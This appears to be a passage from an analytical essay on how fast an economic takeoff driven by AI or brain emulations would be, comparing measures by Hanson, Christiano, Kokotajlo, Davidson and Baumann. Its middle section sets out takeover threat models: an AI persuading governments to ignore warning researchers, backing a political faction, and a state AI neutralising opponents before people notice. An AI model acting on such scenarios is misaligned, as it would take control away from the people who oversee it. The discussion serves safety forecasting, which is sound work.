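The new-sector calculation assumes that the output of ems simply adds to that of everyone else. Christiano objected to this in the case of AI. Machines and people usually make each other more productive, so together they produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone, and the gains appear while the new sector is still small. He thinks that even a modest effect of this kind slows a takeoff considerably.

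Hanson's formula lets us check how much difference it makes. Suppose an em sector that doubles every month combines with an old economy that doubles every 15 years, and *a* is 0.094, as in his fit for the Industrial Revolution. Output then grows by a factor of 2.1 in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so the takeoff barely counts as slow. But it also takes much longer than Hanson expects. Growth takes about ten years to go from 6% above its old rate, his threshold for a noticeable change in his own example, to one doubling every two months.

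In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson gave a reason to expect ems to replace workers more than they help them. He pictured the economy's tasks as a landscape, with the most human ones on high ground and a rising sea covering those that machines do better. For two centuries the sea has risen slowly, and each task that machines took over made the remaining human tasks more valuable. Cars, for example, put saddle makers out of work but raised the pay of the people who designed and built cars. Ems are different because they are close to human ability at almost everything, so the remaining land is a wide plateau that a small further rise would flood all at once.

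The weak point in this picture is that jobs pay different amounts. A human-level em that costs as much to run as a surgeon earns would be worth buying for surgery and little else. As the price fell, ems would spread to less and less well-paid work. Hanson notes in the same article that the computing power a given sum buys has doubled every couple of years. If the best-paid jobs that ems could do pay about ten times as much as the worst-paid, the price would need to fall tenfold to cover them all, which would take nearly seven years at that rate. That is just on the fast side of the table. Ems would probably shorten this period once enough of them worked on making hardware cheaper, and better software could cut the price faster still.

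A second question is whether there would be anything useful to sell before the first good em. Christiano's argument for slow takeoffs depends on a slightly worse version being nearly as valuable. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this online. Yudkowsky granted that precursors always exist, but denied that they always matter. An hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost did, but it was useless as a power source. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI killed everyone, with no four-year doubling beforehand.

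Brain emulation could easily work like the nuclear pile. If the software gets the behaviour of neurons slightly wrong, the result may be a mind that cannot finish a sentence, which no firm would hire at any price. Or it may be a somewhat forgetful person who does useful work, in which case Christiano's reasoning holds. Nobody has come close to emulating a human brain, so there is no evidence either way. But even if every early emulation were useless, the first good ones would still be expensive, and bringing down their cost could itself take some years.

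The em takeoff seems more likely to be fast than slow by Christiano's test. The main way it could be slow is if ems took most of a decade to become cheap, with growth rising visibly throughout. That is entirely possible, but it would take longer than Hanson's five years.

### Whether output has ever taken off fast before

AI Impacts, a research group, asked whether a fast takeoff would have any precedent. Since nobody in the ancient world saw output double in a year, the group used a general version of the test. For any number of years *n*, it looked for a time when world output doubled in *n* years although it had never before doubled in as few as 4*n*. It found two:

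- Between 4000 and 3000 BC output doubled in 1,000 years, and no earlier doubling had taken 4,000 years or less.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC output doubled in 6,000 years, and there is no record of an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less.

Both belong to the spread of farming. The second is less certain because the records are sparse. Towards the end of the preceding period, output took 15,000 years to rise by $0.6 billion. A doubling required a rise of $1.8 billion, which would have taken around 45,000 years at that pace, so a doubling in 24,000 years seems unlikely.

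The years from 1300 to 1600 almost count as a third case. Output doubled in those 300 years but not in the 1,200 years before them. However, it had doubled in the 1,200 years up to 1200 and then shrunk, so the growth after 1300 was partly recovery. The Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, even though it raised the growth rate 67-fold.

This agrees with Hanson's finding that farming arrived abruptly and industry gradually. But the two results are not independent, because both rely heavily on DeLong's reconstruction of ancient output. AI Impacts took its figures from a Wikipedia table that relies mostly on DeLong. It also warned in a May 2020 note that its spreadsheet was temporarily wrong.

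Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, writes that the speed of modern growth could come from a new mode, as Hanson believes, or from one continuous acceleration with no distinct eras. In the simplest kind of continuous acceleration, the growth rate is proportional to output, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. A four-year doubling is followed by a two-year doubling and then a one-year doubling, so the takeoff is always slow. If growth has been accelerating continuously, a fast takeoff would break with most of history. If Hanson is right, the economy can jump to a new mode, and how abruptly it does so depends on whether the new way of life works alongside the old one or pushes it aside. Farming pushed foraging aside because both needed the same land and the same people, and ems would compete with humans for nearly every job.

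## When the two measures give opposite answers

In Hanson's economy, output would grow 4,096-fold in a year without any worker becoming smarter. The situation in late 2026 is nearly the reverse, because the best AI models are becoming more capable very fast while the economy grows at about its usual pace.

### Rising ability, ordinary growth

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures their ability by *time horizon*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, defines this as the length of task a model should complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR tested in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on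 Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that horizons on METR's original plot had doubled every four months, an eightfold rise each year. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still rising exponentially.

An em could do whatever the scanned person could do, so the first good em would start with a METR time horizon as long as the longest projects people manage, and would stay there. Running it faster would not lengthen the horizon, because METR counts the hours a human would need. A kilo-em that finished a twelve-hour task in 43 seconds would score the same as an em that took all twelve hours. Copying it would not lengthen the horizon either, since METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The em economy grows by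 adding minds and computing power, and neither would change the horizon.

A long horizon also does not mean a model can take over a job of that length. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. Most jobs involve other people and produce results that are harder to score. The November update included some tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful.

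Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the shortfall on real work is enormous. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. For the start of September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes, at a success rate of 80%. The gap may differ between companies, since Naam had little data from Anthropic, where METR estimated that AI might be doubling the pace of progress. If the gap is anywhere near as wide as Naam thinks, it would explain much of what the economic figures show.

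Those figures show very little. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026) ran the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy with and without the boom in data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Construction and equipment had raised US output by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The United States imports most of the equipment, and imports do not add to its output.

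They do add to world output, which is what definitions of takeoff use. But the extra spending amounts to 1.3% of US output, and the United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's total, so even if all of it counted, it would be about a third of a percent of world output. It is also spending on AI, whereas a takeoff would show up in what AI produces, and Furman calls the signs of higher productivity so far "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI.

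The broadest check is the tracker in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which the Lab updates monthly. It tests whether each of twelve indicators has moved outside the range expected from its past. The Lab sees "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present". It rates two indicators as strong evidence of a takeoff, three as mild evidence, and seven as neutral, including output and productivity growth.

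The two strong indicators are the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and the share of software and research in what firms own. Both were already rising before 2019, and the Lab deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence, so we can learn little from them about the AI of the past few years. One of the neutral indicators is more relevant to ems. It is an estimate of how each dollar spent on electronics is divided between workers and the owners of machines and software, all the way down the supply chain. If the owners' share reached 100%, the electronics industry could reproduce itself without human labour, which is what ems would make possible. The owners' share is currently flat or slightly falling.

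### Why ability and output come apart

Open Philanthropy's measure of takeoff, which comes from Tom Davidson, is the time AI takes to go from automating 20% of mental work to automating all of it. In the longer *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson distinguishes *capabilities takeoff*, how quickly AI systems taken together approach and pass human intelligence, from *impact takeoff*, how long AI takes to go from a significant effect on the world to one as large as that of farming or industry.

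One of Davidson's measures of economic impact is how long yearly growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%, a rate at which he expects people to struggle to keep up. On the five-year ramp that Hanson's guess implies, this takes about fifteen months. Today's AI has not yet raised yearly growth to 5%.

Davidson considers the combined capabilities of all AIs, so a growing population of ems would be a capabilities takeoff too. The two measures give opposite answers for ems only if "capabilities" means those of a single mind.

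Davidson describes how the speed of AI's progress in ability and the speed of its economic effects could differ in either direction. Regulation, worries about safety or a shortage of equipment might keep capable AI out of the economy for decades, so a fast rise in ability would have a slow effect. Or firms might adopt each generation of AI more quickly than the last, so the effects would arrive faster than the abilities did.

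Physical equipment also limits growth. In Davidson's growth model, an infinite amount of mental work would raise output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of machines and buildings stayed the same. Hanson's economy would reach that fourfold increase, or two doublings, in its first two months. After that, as in Hanson's estimate, the pace would depend on how fast factories could copy themselves.

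AI is also good at some tasks and bad at others, and the tasks it cannot do limit total output. Suppose everything people make requires many kinds of task in fixed proportions. Machines do some of them at almost no cost, and the workers they replace move to the others. If machines do a fraction *f* of the tasks, output is 1/(1 − *f*) times what it was. If machines take over another tenth of the original tasks each year, output rises by 11% in the first year and 20% in the fifth, and doubles in the ninth. Ability improves steadily, but most of the growth comes at the end.

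The delay is just as long when machines simply compete with people, as in the earlier example of a small em sector that doubles every month.

Yudkowsky expects the delay to last right up to the catastrophe. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, he pointed out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would barely speed up the process. He expects such obstacles to keep growth ordinary until the catastrophe. On this view, Furman's small numbers aren't reassuring, because they would look the same a year beforehand.

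Ems would meet fewer of these obstacles. A firm that uses AI has to reorganise its work around a machine that writes excellent code but misjudges what a customer wants. An em has a human's mix of strengths and weaknesses, so it could take over a human's job without the job being redesigned. It would also bring the training and experience of the person scanned, whereas METR compares the models it tests to a new employee who knows little about the project. Any rise in ability would be over before the growth began. The best emulation might have been of a mouse a few years before the first human em, but after that the economy would spend years copying the same kind of worker.

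### The moment that output can miss

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo objects to measuring takeoff by output at all. He argues that what matters is the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. He expects this to be more a gradual loss of influence than a single day, and thinks it could easily come years before world output speeds up.

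Growth and the loss of control would both be effects of AI's abilities, but perhaps of different abilities, and each would follow after its own delay. Anyone who expects them to arrive together has to explain why the abilities and the delays should match. Kokotajlo gives several ways in which control could go first:

- Speeding up the whole economy means replacing a large share of workers, so the AI has to cost less than they do. A single very clever AI that cost a million dollars a day could still be the power behind a political faction.
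- New products need designs, tests and factories, and these can take years. Cortés conquered Mexico in two.
- An AI whose goals conflict with human interests need not conquer anything. It might only have to persuade governments to ignore the few researchers who warn about it, and many respected people would already be saying the same thing.
- Rival powers might keep their best AI secret, as in a cold war, and sell little of it.

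Kokotajlo uses the European empires as a historical example. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. World output was still on the path it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not pick up much until about 1850. Someone watching only output would have noticed the change about 150 years late. Kokotajlo admits that the analogy is far from perfect, but it does show that a modest advantage can decide who rules before it makes the world much richer.

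He proposes judging takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return. The more of these conditions hold, the slower the takeoff: small failures have given warning, the AIs differ from one another, many people are worried, several projects are at the front, and the world has already become strange. He then describes two cases in which this definition gives the opposite answer to Christiano's test, under which a takeoff is slow if output doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

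In one scenario, weaker AIs are so profitable that everybody is alarmed in good time, but new products take years to spread. Growth then jumps from 3% a year to 300%, which is slow by Kokotajlo's definition and fast by Christiano's. In the other scenario, a government takes over the country's big computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. It neutralises its opponents before many people have noticed it. Because the AI is expensive, the economy speeds up only gradually, and the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition.

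Christiano expects growth and power to arrive much closer together. He argued in 2018 that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would bring growth almost as fast and military strength almost as great. Davidson uses output as his measure partly because it tends to go with military power and the level of technology, but he agrees with Kokotajlo that economic signs may appear long after dangerous abilities do.

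Another argument for using output as the measure is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be dangerous, so some useful AI should come before dangerous AI. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require AI to take over roughly 30% of human tasks, and that by then it could probably do at least one dangerous thing.

The disagreement depends on what sort of power people have in mind. A war fought with drones and shells needs factories, and a country that can build factories quickly will also have fast growth. Hacking, propaganda and court politics need only a few capable machines. Christiano's argument is strong for wars that depend on factories but weak for these other contests.

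Ems fit Christiano's picture better than most kinds of AI. Kokotajlo's million-dollar-a-day adviser is dangerous because it is cleverer than anyone it deals with. An em at that price would be only as capable as a talented human adviser, and hiring the person it was copied from would be cheaper. An em's dangerous skills also could not arrive before its useful ones, because copying a person copies all their skills at once. Ems gain power over humans by being numerous, fast and cheap. That takes hardware, and building hardware makes their economy grow.

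Yet power could still shift before the output statistics did. A million human-equivalents would be only one for every 8,000 people alive, but if they all worked on codebreaking and weapons, they would do a million years of research in a year. Shulman's imagined project, which keeps its ems to itself, is an example of the hoarding Kokotajlo describes. If the number of ems doubled every month, they would need about nine months to go from a million to doing 6% as much work as everybody alive. Output might therefore lag behind power by most of a year. That is shorter than the lag of several years or more in Kokotajlo's scenarios, but the em era itself would last little more than a year.

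### The machines' share of the economy

In *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, Tobias Baumann suggests measuring how long autonomous machines take to go from 10% of world economic activity to 90%. This measure depends on neither the machines' intelligence nor the growth of output. He doubts that AI will ever be "human-level" in a useful sense, because its strengths are so uneven that once it matches people at the task they do best, it will be far ahead at nearly all the others.

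When ems produce 10% of total output, they produce one-ninth as much as everyone else, and when they produce 90%, they produce nine times as much. If everyone else's output stays the same, em output has to grow 81-fold in between, which is 6.3 doublings, or a little over six months at one doubling a month. World output grows ninefold in that time. If the rest of the economy kept doubling every 15 years, the change would take about one day longer. The result doesn't depend on how small the em sector was to begin with, which is an advantage over Christiano's test and over any measure that starts timing from the first em.

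If the old economy stands still, a sector that triples its output every year takes exactly four years to grow from 10% to 90% of the total, because its size relative to the old economy must increase 81-fold, and 81 is 3 to the power of 4. Christiano's test also switches from slow to fast takeoff at this growth rate. A rise from 10% to 90% in less than four years therefore goes with a fast takeoff, and a six-month rise is far below that threshold.

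Baumann also suggests testing whether a takeoff accelerates by comparing the time from 10% to 50% with the time from 50% to 90%. The em takeover is quick but does not accelerate, since both stages take just over three months. The times are equal because each stage is a ninefold rise relative to the rest of the world.

By the same measure, today's AI has not begun a takeoff. Carollo and colleagues found that the firms that make AI models had become a noticeable part of the software industry, but that is far from 10% of the whole economy. Baumann would start timing the takeoff only when AI's abilities were put to work. If machines could do the work but nobody used them, he suggests counting what they could take over, though that would be much harder to measure.

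Prices could also distort the result. When machines make something very cheap, people often spend a smaller share of their income on it. Farms produce far more food than two centuries ago but make up a much smaller share of the economy. Machines might do nearly all the work and still earn much less than 90% of total income if people kept a few tasks that machines could not do. This is a serious problem for uneven AI but a minor one for ems, who could do almost any job.

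In Hanson's economy, ems' share of activity would be much larger than their share of the resources they control, which is another problem for Baumann, who treats the two shares as close enough. Ems would do nearly all the work for wages that barely covered their hardware, while retired humans could still own a large part of that hardware.

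## How fast the growth looks to fast and slow minds

Bostrom's months, Christiano's four years and Baumann's climb from 10% to 90% are all measured in clock time. A kilo-em experiences a thousand years in each calendar year, so growth looks much slower from inside the em cities than from outside.

To convert between the two, multiply. If output doubles every *T* years of clock time and a mind runs at *s* times human speed, that mind experiences a doubling time of *s* × *T* years, and over one of its own years output grows by a factor of 2 to the power of 1/(*s* × *T*). With output doubling every month:

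| Mind | Speed (human = 1) | One doubling feels like | Growth over one subjective year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological human, or em at human speed | 1 | 1 month | 4,096 times |
| Faster em | 180 | 15 years | 4.7% |
| Kilo-em | 1,000 | 83 years | 0.8% |
| Very fast em | 1,000,000 | 83,000 years | 0.0008% |
| Slow retired em | 1/1,000 | 44 minutes | The em era ends within a day |
| Very slow retired em | 1/1,000,000 | 2.6 seconds | The em era ends in about a minute |

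When the economy doubles every month, an em running at 180 times human speed experiences each doubling as 15 years, the same as people do today. Faster ems see the economy grow more slowly than we do. A kilo-em experiences a doubling as 83 years, which falls between the 15-year doublings of the industrial era and the 1,000-year doublings of farming. Someone who remembered life before the scan and woke as a kilo-em would feel that growth had slowed more than fivefold, although on the calendar it had sped up 180 times. Growth would seem slower because thinking had sped up 1,000 times. This is why Hanson expects the em world to seem more stable to its inhabitants than ours seems to us. A kilo-em who applied Christiano's test in subjective years would conclude that there had been no takeoff, since output would never double within one of those years.

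The bottom rows describe ems who can no longer compete with younger workers and retire to a slower, cheaper life. Hanson calculates that an em at a millionth of human speed would experience one minute if the em era lasted two years. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explained how he estimated the speed of the slowest ems. Halving an em's speed halves its computing bill but leaves the cost of storing its memories unchanged, so slowing down further saves little once storage is the larger cost. Using estimates of the brain's memory and computing power, Hanson put that point at around a ten-billionth of human speed, with a very wide range on either side. An em that had run at that speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. To these retirees, the takeoff would seem far more sudden than to any biological human.

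### Why a thousand times

An em's cost rises in proportion to its speed, so a buyer gets the same amount of thought per dollar from one fast em as from many slow ones. Hanson guessed in *Fast Em Bosses*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that beyond about a million times human speed each further gain costs more than the last. Below that limit, employers' needs determine how fast ems run.

Employers need workers whose training stays useful. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, Hanson said that an em running at 1,000 times human speed experiences about a century while the economy doubles in a month. By then, its mind has become too fragile to compete with younger ones, and it has to retire. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, on Overcoming Bias, he argued that if a career of a century or more fits inside one doubling, what an em learned early on is still relevant at the end. An em at only 100 times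 human speed would need a full calendar year for a career of the same length, and by the end the economy would be 4,096 times larger than the one it had trained for.

Running much faster than 1,000 times human speed limits which other ems an em can easily talk to. Ems mostly meet in virtual reality, where conversation becomes awkward once signals take longer to arrive than people take to react. Hanson estimates that kilo-ems can meet comfortably if their hardware is within 15 kilometres of each other. Light covers that distance and back in a ten-thousandth of a second, which a kilo-em experiences as a tenth of a second, about as long as a quick human reaction. An em ten times faster could talk easily only with ems within 1.5 kilometres. So at roughly a thousand times human speed, an em can keep one career for life and still chat with anybody in a large city.

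The figure is rough, since fitting a century into a month takes about 1,200 times human speed. *Variations*, a chapter of Hanson's book, gives a range of a factor of four on either side of 1,000, so a doubling would feel like 21 to 333 years. Growth looks slower than today's across that whole range. Hanson also expects typical speeds to decline gradually during the em era, because cities would spread out and signals would take longer to cross them.

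Growth could look less calm to fast minds if output doubled every week or every day, as Hanson thought it eventually might. With weekly doubling, a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, would experience a doubling every 19 years, much as people do now. With daily doubling, it would experience one every 2.7 years, more than five times faster than people do today. Ems could respond by speeding up, but to fit a century into a day they would have to run at about 37,000 times human speed, and could then talk comfortably only with ems less than half a kilometre away.

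Hanson's argument also uses output growth to estimate how quickly jobs change, which probably overstates the pressure on ems to run fast. In *Researcher Returns Diminish* he considers the possibility that half of the em economy's growth comes from making more ems. Adding copies of existing offices would not make anyone's training obsolete, so jobs would change only half as fast as output doubled. Ems could then run at 500 times human speed and still fit a career into one round of change. At that speed they would see output double every 42 subjective years, which is still slow by present standards.

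Not every em would run at the typical speed. Hanson expected bosses to run faster, both to coordinate work and to out-think the other side in negotiations. Ems who operated machinery would match their speed to the machine's movements, and ems who often talked to biological humans would run at close to human speed. An em lawyer with human clients would therefore experience each doubling as about a month, as the clients would, while a faster colleague with the same kind of mind would experience it as a lifetime.

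### The same economy at human speed

We can test where the calm in the lawyer's case comes from by replacing a billion kilo-ems with a trillion ems who run at human speed. The new workforce needs about as much hardware and does about as much work, so output still doubles every month.

Someone who takes a two-week holiday now returns to an economy 38% larger. A four-year degree would span 48 doublings, far more than the whole em era contains. Ten doublings, which kilo-ems would experience over eight centuries, pass in ten months for these workers. Yet they have the same memories, skills and temperaments as the kilo-ems they replaced. Growth seems calm to kilo-ems because their minds run fast, not because they are at human level.

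One objection is that the slower workforce would not keep up monthly doubling, since no one would have time to learn a new job and the economy would lose its fast managers. The training problem is easy to solve, because ems can change speed. A firm could run one trainee at 1,000 times human speed, so that it finished a five-year course in under two days, and then slow the graduate down and copy it. The loss of fast managers would be harder to fix. But even if it tripled the doubling time to three months, workers would still see output grow 16-fold in a year. For them to see growth as slow as today's, the economy would have to slow down 180-fold, and then it would no longer be the economy Hanson describes.

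A mind far cleverer than any human, running at 1,000 times human speed, would find the em economy just as stable. Even a *foom* that took one day of clock time would last 2,700 subjective years for an AI that thought a million times faster than people do. How fast a change seems to the minds inside it is therefore poor evidence of how capable they are or how much they are changing the world.

### Growth without raises

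The kilo-em's 0.8% a year is growth in the whole economy. Most of it comes from adding ems, so hardly any would reach an individual worker. In *Variations*, wages even decline, because they follow the falling cost of hardware. The number of human-equivalents therefore grows faster than output.

If the work that ems do grows 2.2-fold each time output doubles, output per human-equivalent falls by 9% with each doubling. A kilo-em would experience this as a loss of about 0.1% a year, too little to notice. The loss also matters less because an em's main expense is its own hardware, which is also getting cheaper. It could keep paying for its existence without ever getting a raise, more like a medieval farmer than an office worker today. People and ems who owned land, factories or shares would do much better, because they would own part of an economy that doubled every month.

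The human-speed ems in the thought experiment would not get richer either. Their world would change very quickly, with new districts every week and many new colleagues, but they would earn just enough to keep running.

A kilo-em would also find the physical world slow. A calendar day would feel like 2.7 years to it. A cup dropped from one metre would seem to take seven and a half minutes to reach the floor. A van delivering a parcel 15 kilometres across a city at 30 kilometres an hour would take half an hour of clock time, which would feel like three weeks to the em waiting for it. Hanson expects this to encourage very local production and to discourage space travel almost entirely.

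This difference in speed also explains how an economy can double in a month without seeming hectic to the people who run it. Most of the growth consists of physical work, such as making chips and laying cooling pipes. If a factory takes a month to build its own replacement, that month lasts 83 subjective years for its engineers, so they have a lifetime to plan the next one. A human-speed team would barely have agreed on a design before it was out of date.

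### Economic time and political time

Subjective time varies from mind to mind, but Baumann suggests two other measures of time that apply to a whole society. *Economic time* measures economic growth. He puts the present doubling time of world output at about 20 years, so 20 years of economic time pass whenever output doubles, however long that takes on the calendar. Output would quadruple during a transition that took 40 years of economic time. *Political time* measures social change in the same way. Ten years of political time bring ten times as much change in the relative power of people, institutions and values as an average year does now.

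On the economic clock, one month of the em era counts as 20 years and the era's ten doublings count as two centuries. Ems go from 10% to 90% of world output in six months or so, which comes to 63 years of economic time, long enough for a gradual social change. A kilo-em would experience those six months as about 530 years.

Economic time also allows a comparison with earlier changes of era. Taking 3,000 years for the change to farming, 300 for industry and Hanson's five for ems, and assuming that the growth rate rose by the same proportion each year, gives these results:

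| Change | Clock time | Doublings of output during the change | Economic time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging to farming | 3,000 years | 0.5 | 10 years |
| Farming to industry | 300 years | 4.7 | 90 years |
| Industry to ems | 5 years | 11.5 | 230 years |

The em change would be by far the quickest of the three on the calendar but the slowest in economic time, because so much growth would fit into its five years. Hanson only guessed at the durations behind these figures, but the em change would have to take less than two years to be quicker than the industrial one in economic time. If ems instead started as a small sector that doubled every month, going from 0.1% to 90% of the economy would take about 70 years of economic time, which is between the durations of the two earlier changes. Either way, the em takeoff does not look exceptionally abrupt in economic time. Baumann finds it plausible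 that a takeoff would be fast in physical time and much slower in economic or political time, and the em estimates fit the economic part of that view.

Political time is harder to apply, since nobody has a unit for it. Baumann thinks economic growth might be a good approximation to the rate of political change, but he suspects that politics would lag behind a sudden acceleration. Among ems it might not lag much, since a politician who ran at 1,000 times human speed could serve a four-year term in 35 hours. Baumann notes in passing that if power drifts at random, the total change grows only with the square root of time, because many of the shifts cancel out. A thousand subjective years would then amount to about 32 years of political time, but all thousand would count if power moved steadily in one direction. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of em clans to dominate the politics of em cities.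 Their rivalries might well look like random drift, although the shift of economic weight from humans to ems would go in only one direction.

### Whose clock should count

The best argument for using subjective time is that ems would have most of the experience during the takeoff. A billion ems running at 1,000 times human speed would live through a trillion years of experience in each calendar year, compared with 8 billion for all the biological humans alive today. If the worry about a fast takeoff is that the world would change faster than people could adapt, it would not apply to over 99% of the life lived during the takeoff, because the ems would experience the change as slow.

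But a firm could make any takeoff subjectively slow by buying faster hardware, without changing anything else about it. In the thought experiment, the same factories went up in the same month whether the workers ran at human speed or a thousand times faster. The takeoff would seem fast to the human-speed workers and slow to the faster ones, so subjective speed mostly measures the inhabitants' experience rather than the takeoff itself. Even within one world, the boss, the lawyer and the retiree would disagree about how fast it was.

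Measuring time in economic doublings makes historical eras easier to compare. In his Overcoming Bias post *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, Hanson observes that each past era had a major cycle lasting about a third of its doubling time: the ice ages for foragers, the rise and fall of empires for farmers, and the business cycle for industry. The em equivalent would last about a week, which a kilo-em, running at a thousand times human speed, would experience as 19 years. He also points out that new ways of calculating and communicating spread in roughly the middle of each era, such as writing and mathematics among farmers. Hanson acknowledges that three cases make a weak pattern, but no one could have noticed it by comparing calendar dates, on which the whole em era lasts only a year or two.

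Economic time can't settle whether growth is fast, though, because by Baumann's definition output always doubles every 20 years of it. The output measure of takeoff is therefore meaningless on this clock. Baumann acknowledges that the clock would also stop if the economy stagnated and run backwards if it shrank. And a doubling in the em era might bring less novelty than a doubling today. If half of the growth came from making more ems, the two centuries of economic time in the em era would contain only about one century's worth of new methods.

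Clock time is the most relevant measure when someone has to respond in it. Bostrom's ranges reflect how long people would have to react, and people react in clock time. Hanson expects biological humans to live through only days while a typical em lives through years, and to adapt only modestly to ems before the em era ends. The 83 years that a kilo-em has to think about each doubling wouldn't help a parliament that needs months to pass a law. The ems' own governments could use that time to debate for decades a problem that was a few weeks old on the calendar. So the em takeoff is slow for problems that ems can be left to solve and fast for those that humans want to decide for themselves. Neither humans nor retired ems would have much time to influence what follows the em era, though Hanson says in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that both will care greatly about it.

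## Whether the workers would stay at human level

Part of what makes Hanson's scenario seem manageable is that its workers are people. They think faster than biological humans and there are far more of them, but nobody has to deal with an unfamiliar kind of mind. Some AI safety researchers have therefore asked whether it would be better if ems arrived before other kinds of AI. The argument that they would bring a gentler takeoff has four steps:

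1. An em starts with the abilities of the person scanned.
2. Nobody understands the brain well enough to redesign it, so an em's abilities stay roughly where they started.
3. Ems can therefore become more powerful only by running faster or becoming more numerous. Both require hardware, which takes time to build.
4. Humans therefore have time to respond, and they face minds that think and feel much as they do.

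Bostrom considers this argument in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, which Katja Grace summarised for the book's online reading group in *Superintelligence 27*. He treats a slower takeoff as one of three supposed advantages of emulation. The other two are that people already know how human minds perform and that ems would inherit human values. He has doubts about all three. Nobody knows how a modified em would behave. Human nature may be a poor template, and a copy accurate enough to do a job might not be accurate enough to keep the original's values.

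Bostrom isn't sure why the takeoff would be slower, but he suggests two possible reasons. Ems would be faster and more numerous than humans without being much cleverer. They might also use computers less efficiently than other AI, which would leave a smaller *hardware overhang*, the stock of existing computers that a new kind of mind could immediately use. He thinks a slower takeoff would give people more chance to keep control, but would also make it more likely that several rival powers end up sharing the world, which he considers bad.

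### Which technology comes last

The size of the overhang depends on which requirement for emulation is met last. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon said emulation needs computers, brain imaging, and enough neuroscience to interpret the images. If computers came last, the first ems would be slow and expensive, and their number could grow only as fast as factories made hardware. Salamon thought neuroscience was more likely to be the bottleneck. In that case computing power would accumulate before the first good em existed, and that em could then spread across the available computers as quickly as any other software.

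If the world had a hundred times as much spare hardware as the first ems needed, the ems could skip 6.6 of the ten or so doublings that Hanson expects in the whole em era. Salamon's guess looks more plausible now than when she made it, because companies have since built enormous data centres for conventional AI, while only a few hundred people work directly on emulation. The chips in those data centres may not suit simulated neurons, but they would still be a large head start. Grace also doubted that ems would bring a slower transition than other AI, because she saw an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation.

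Once ems had filled the spare computers, they would have to wait for factories to build more. The argument about hardware therefore holds for most of the em era but fails in the first few months, when people would have had the least time to prepare.

### Changing the brains

Hanson accepts that employers would copy the best people and adjust the copies a little. If ability followed a bell curve, the most able thousand of the world's 8 billion people would all be at least 5.2 standard deviations above average, and the most able person would be at about 6.3. A firm that could already choose among the thousand would therefore gain little by searching harder.

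Adjusting has no such obvious limit, and Alexander thought Hanson had badly underestimated how far it would go. Hanson suggested that competition might lead ems to suppress their sexuality. Alexander expected this to happen almost immediately, followed by stronger changes. Stimulant drugs help people concentrate, and their main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health. An em has no body to damage, and a firm could apply the effect to selected parts of its brain and reload a saved copy if something went wrong. Whoever controlled an em's reward centre, the part of the brain that makes things feel good, could make it want only to finish its task.

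Alexander also expected the science to move quickly. Research on living brains is slow because surgery is dangerous and most of the useful experiments would be unethical. Ems would remove much of the danger, and a laboratory could test a change on thousands of identical copies. He expected the workers to become so altered that they were no longer human in any way that mattered.

Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that this underrates how well human minds already work. Evolution kept our habits because they helped our ancestors compete, so he thought it made more sense to repair and repurpose them than to remove them. Workers who take breaks get more done, and letting their minds wander helps them notice problems they would miss while focused. People who only do the task in front of them often lose out to colleagues who are better at office politics. Hanson's example was Alexander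 himself, a full-time psychiatrist who also wrote long essays, and whom an em economy would want to copy more or less as he was. But Hanson claimed only that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive in the *early* em era, and he offered no assurances about the long term.

A reader commenting on Hanson's reply explains why firms would keep trying anyway. If a laboratory altered an em to do the same work with 10% less computing power, the em's copies could take over a whole industry. If they paid 5% of their wages to the laboratory, it would collect 5% of the industry's wage bill until somebody made a better em. With that much income available, many laboratories would try to make such improvements.

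This is a strong argument that firms would alter ems, but most of the changes it and Alexander describe would make workers cheaper or more single-minded, not smarter. A 10% saving in computing power equals about four days of growth when output doubles every month. An em on permanent stimulants would work like a person on a very good day. So Alexander's objection weakens the claim that humans would be dealing with familiar minds more than it weakens the claim that those minds would stay near human ability.

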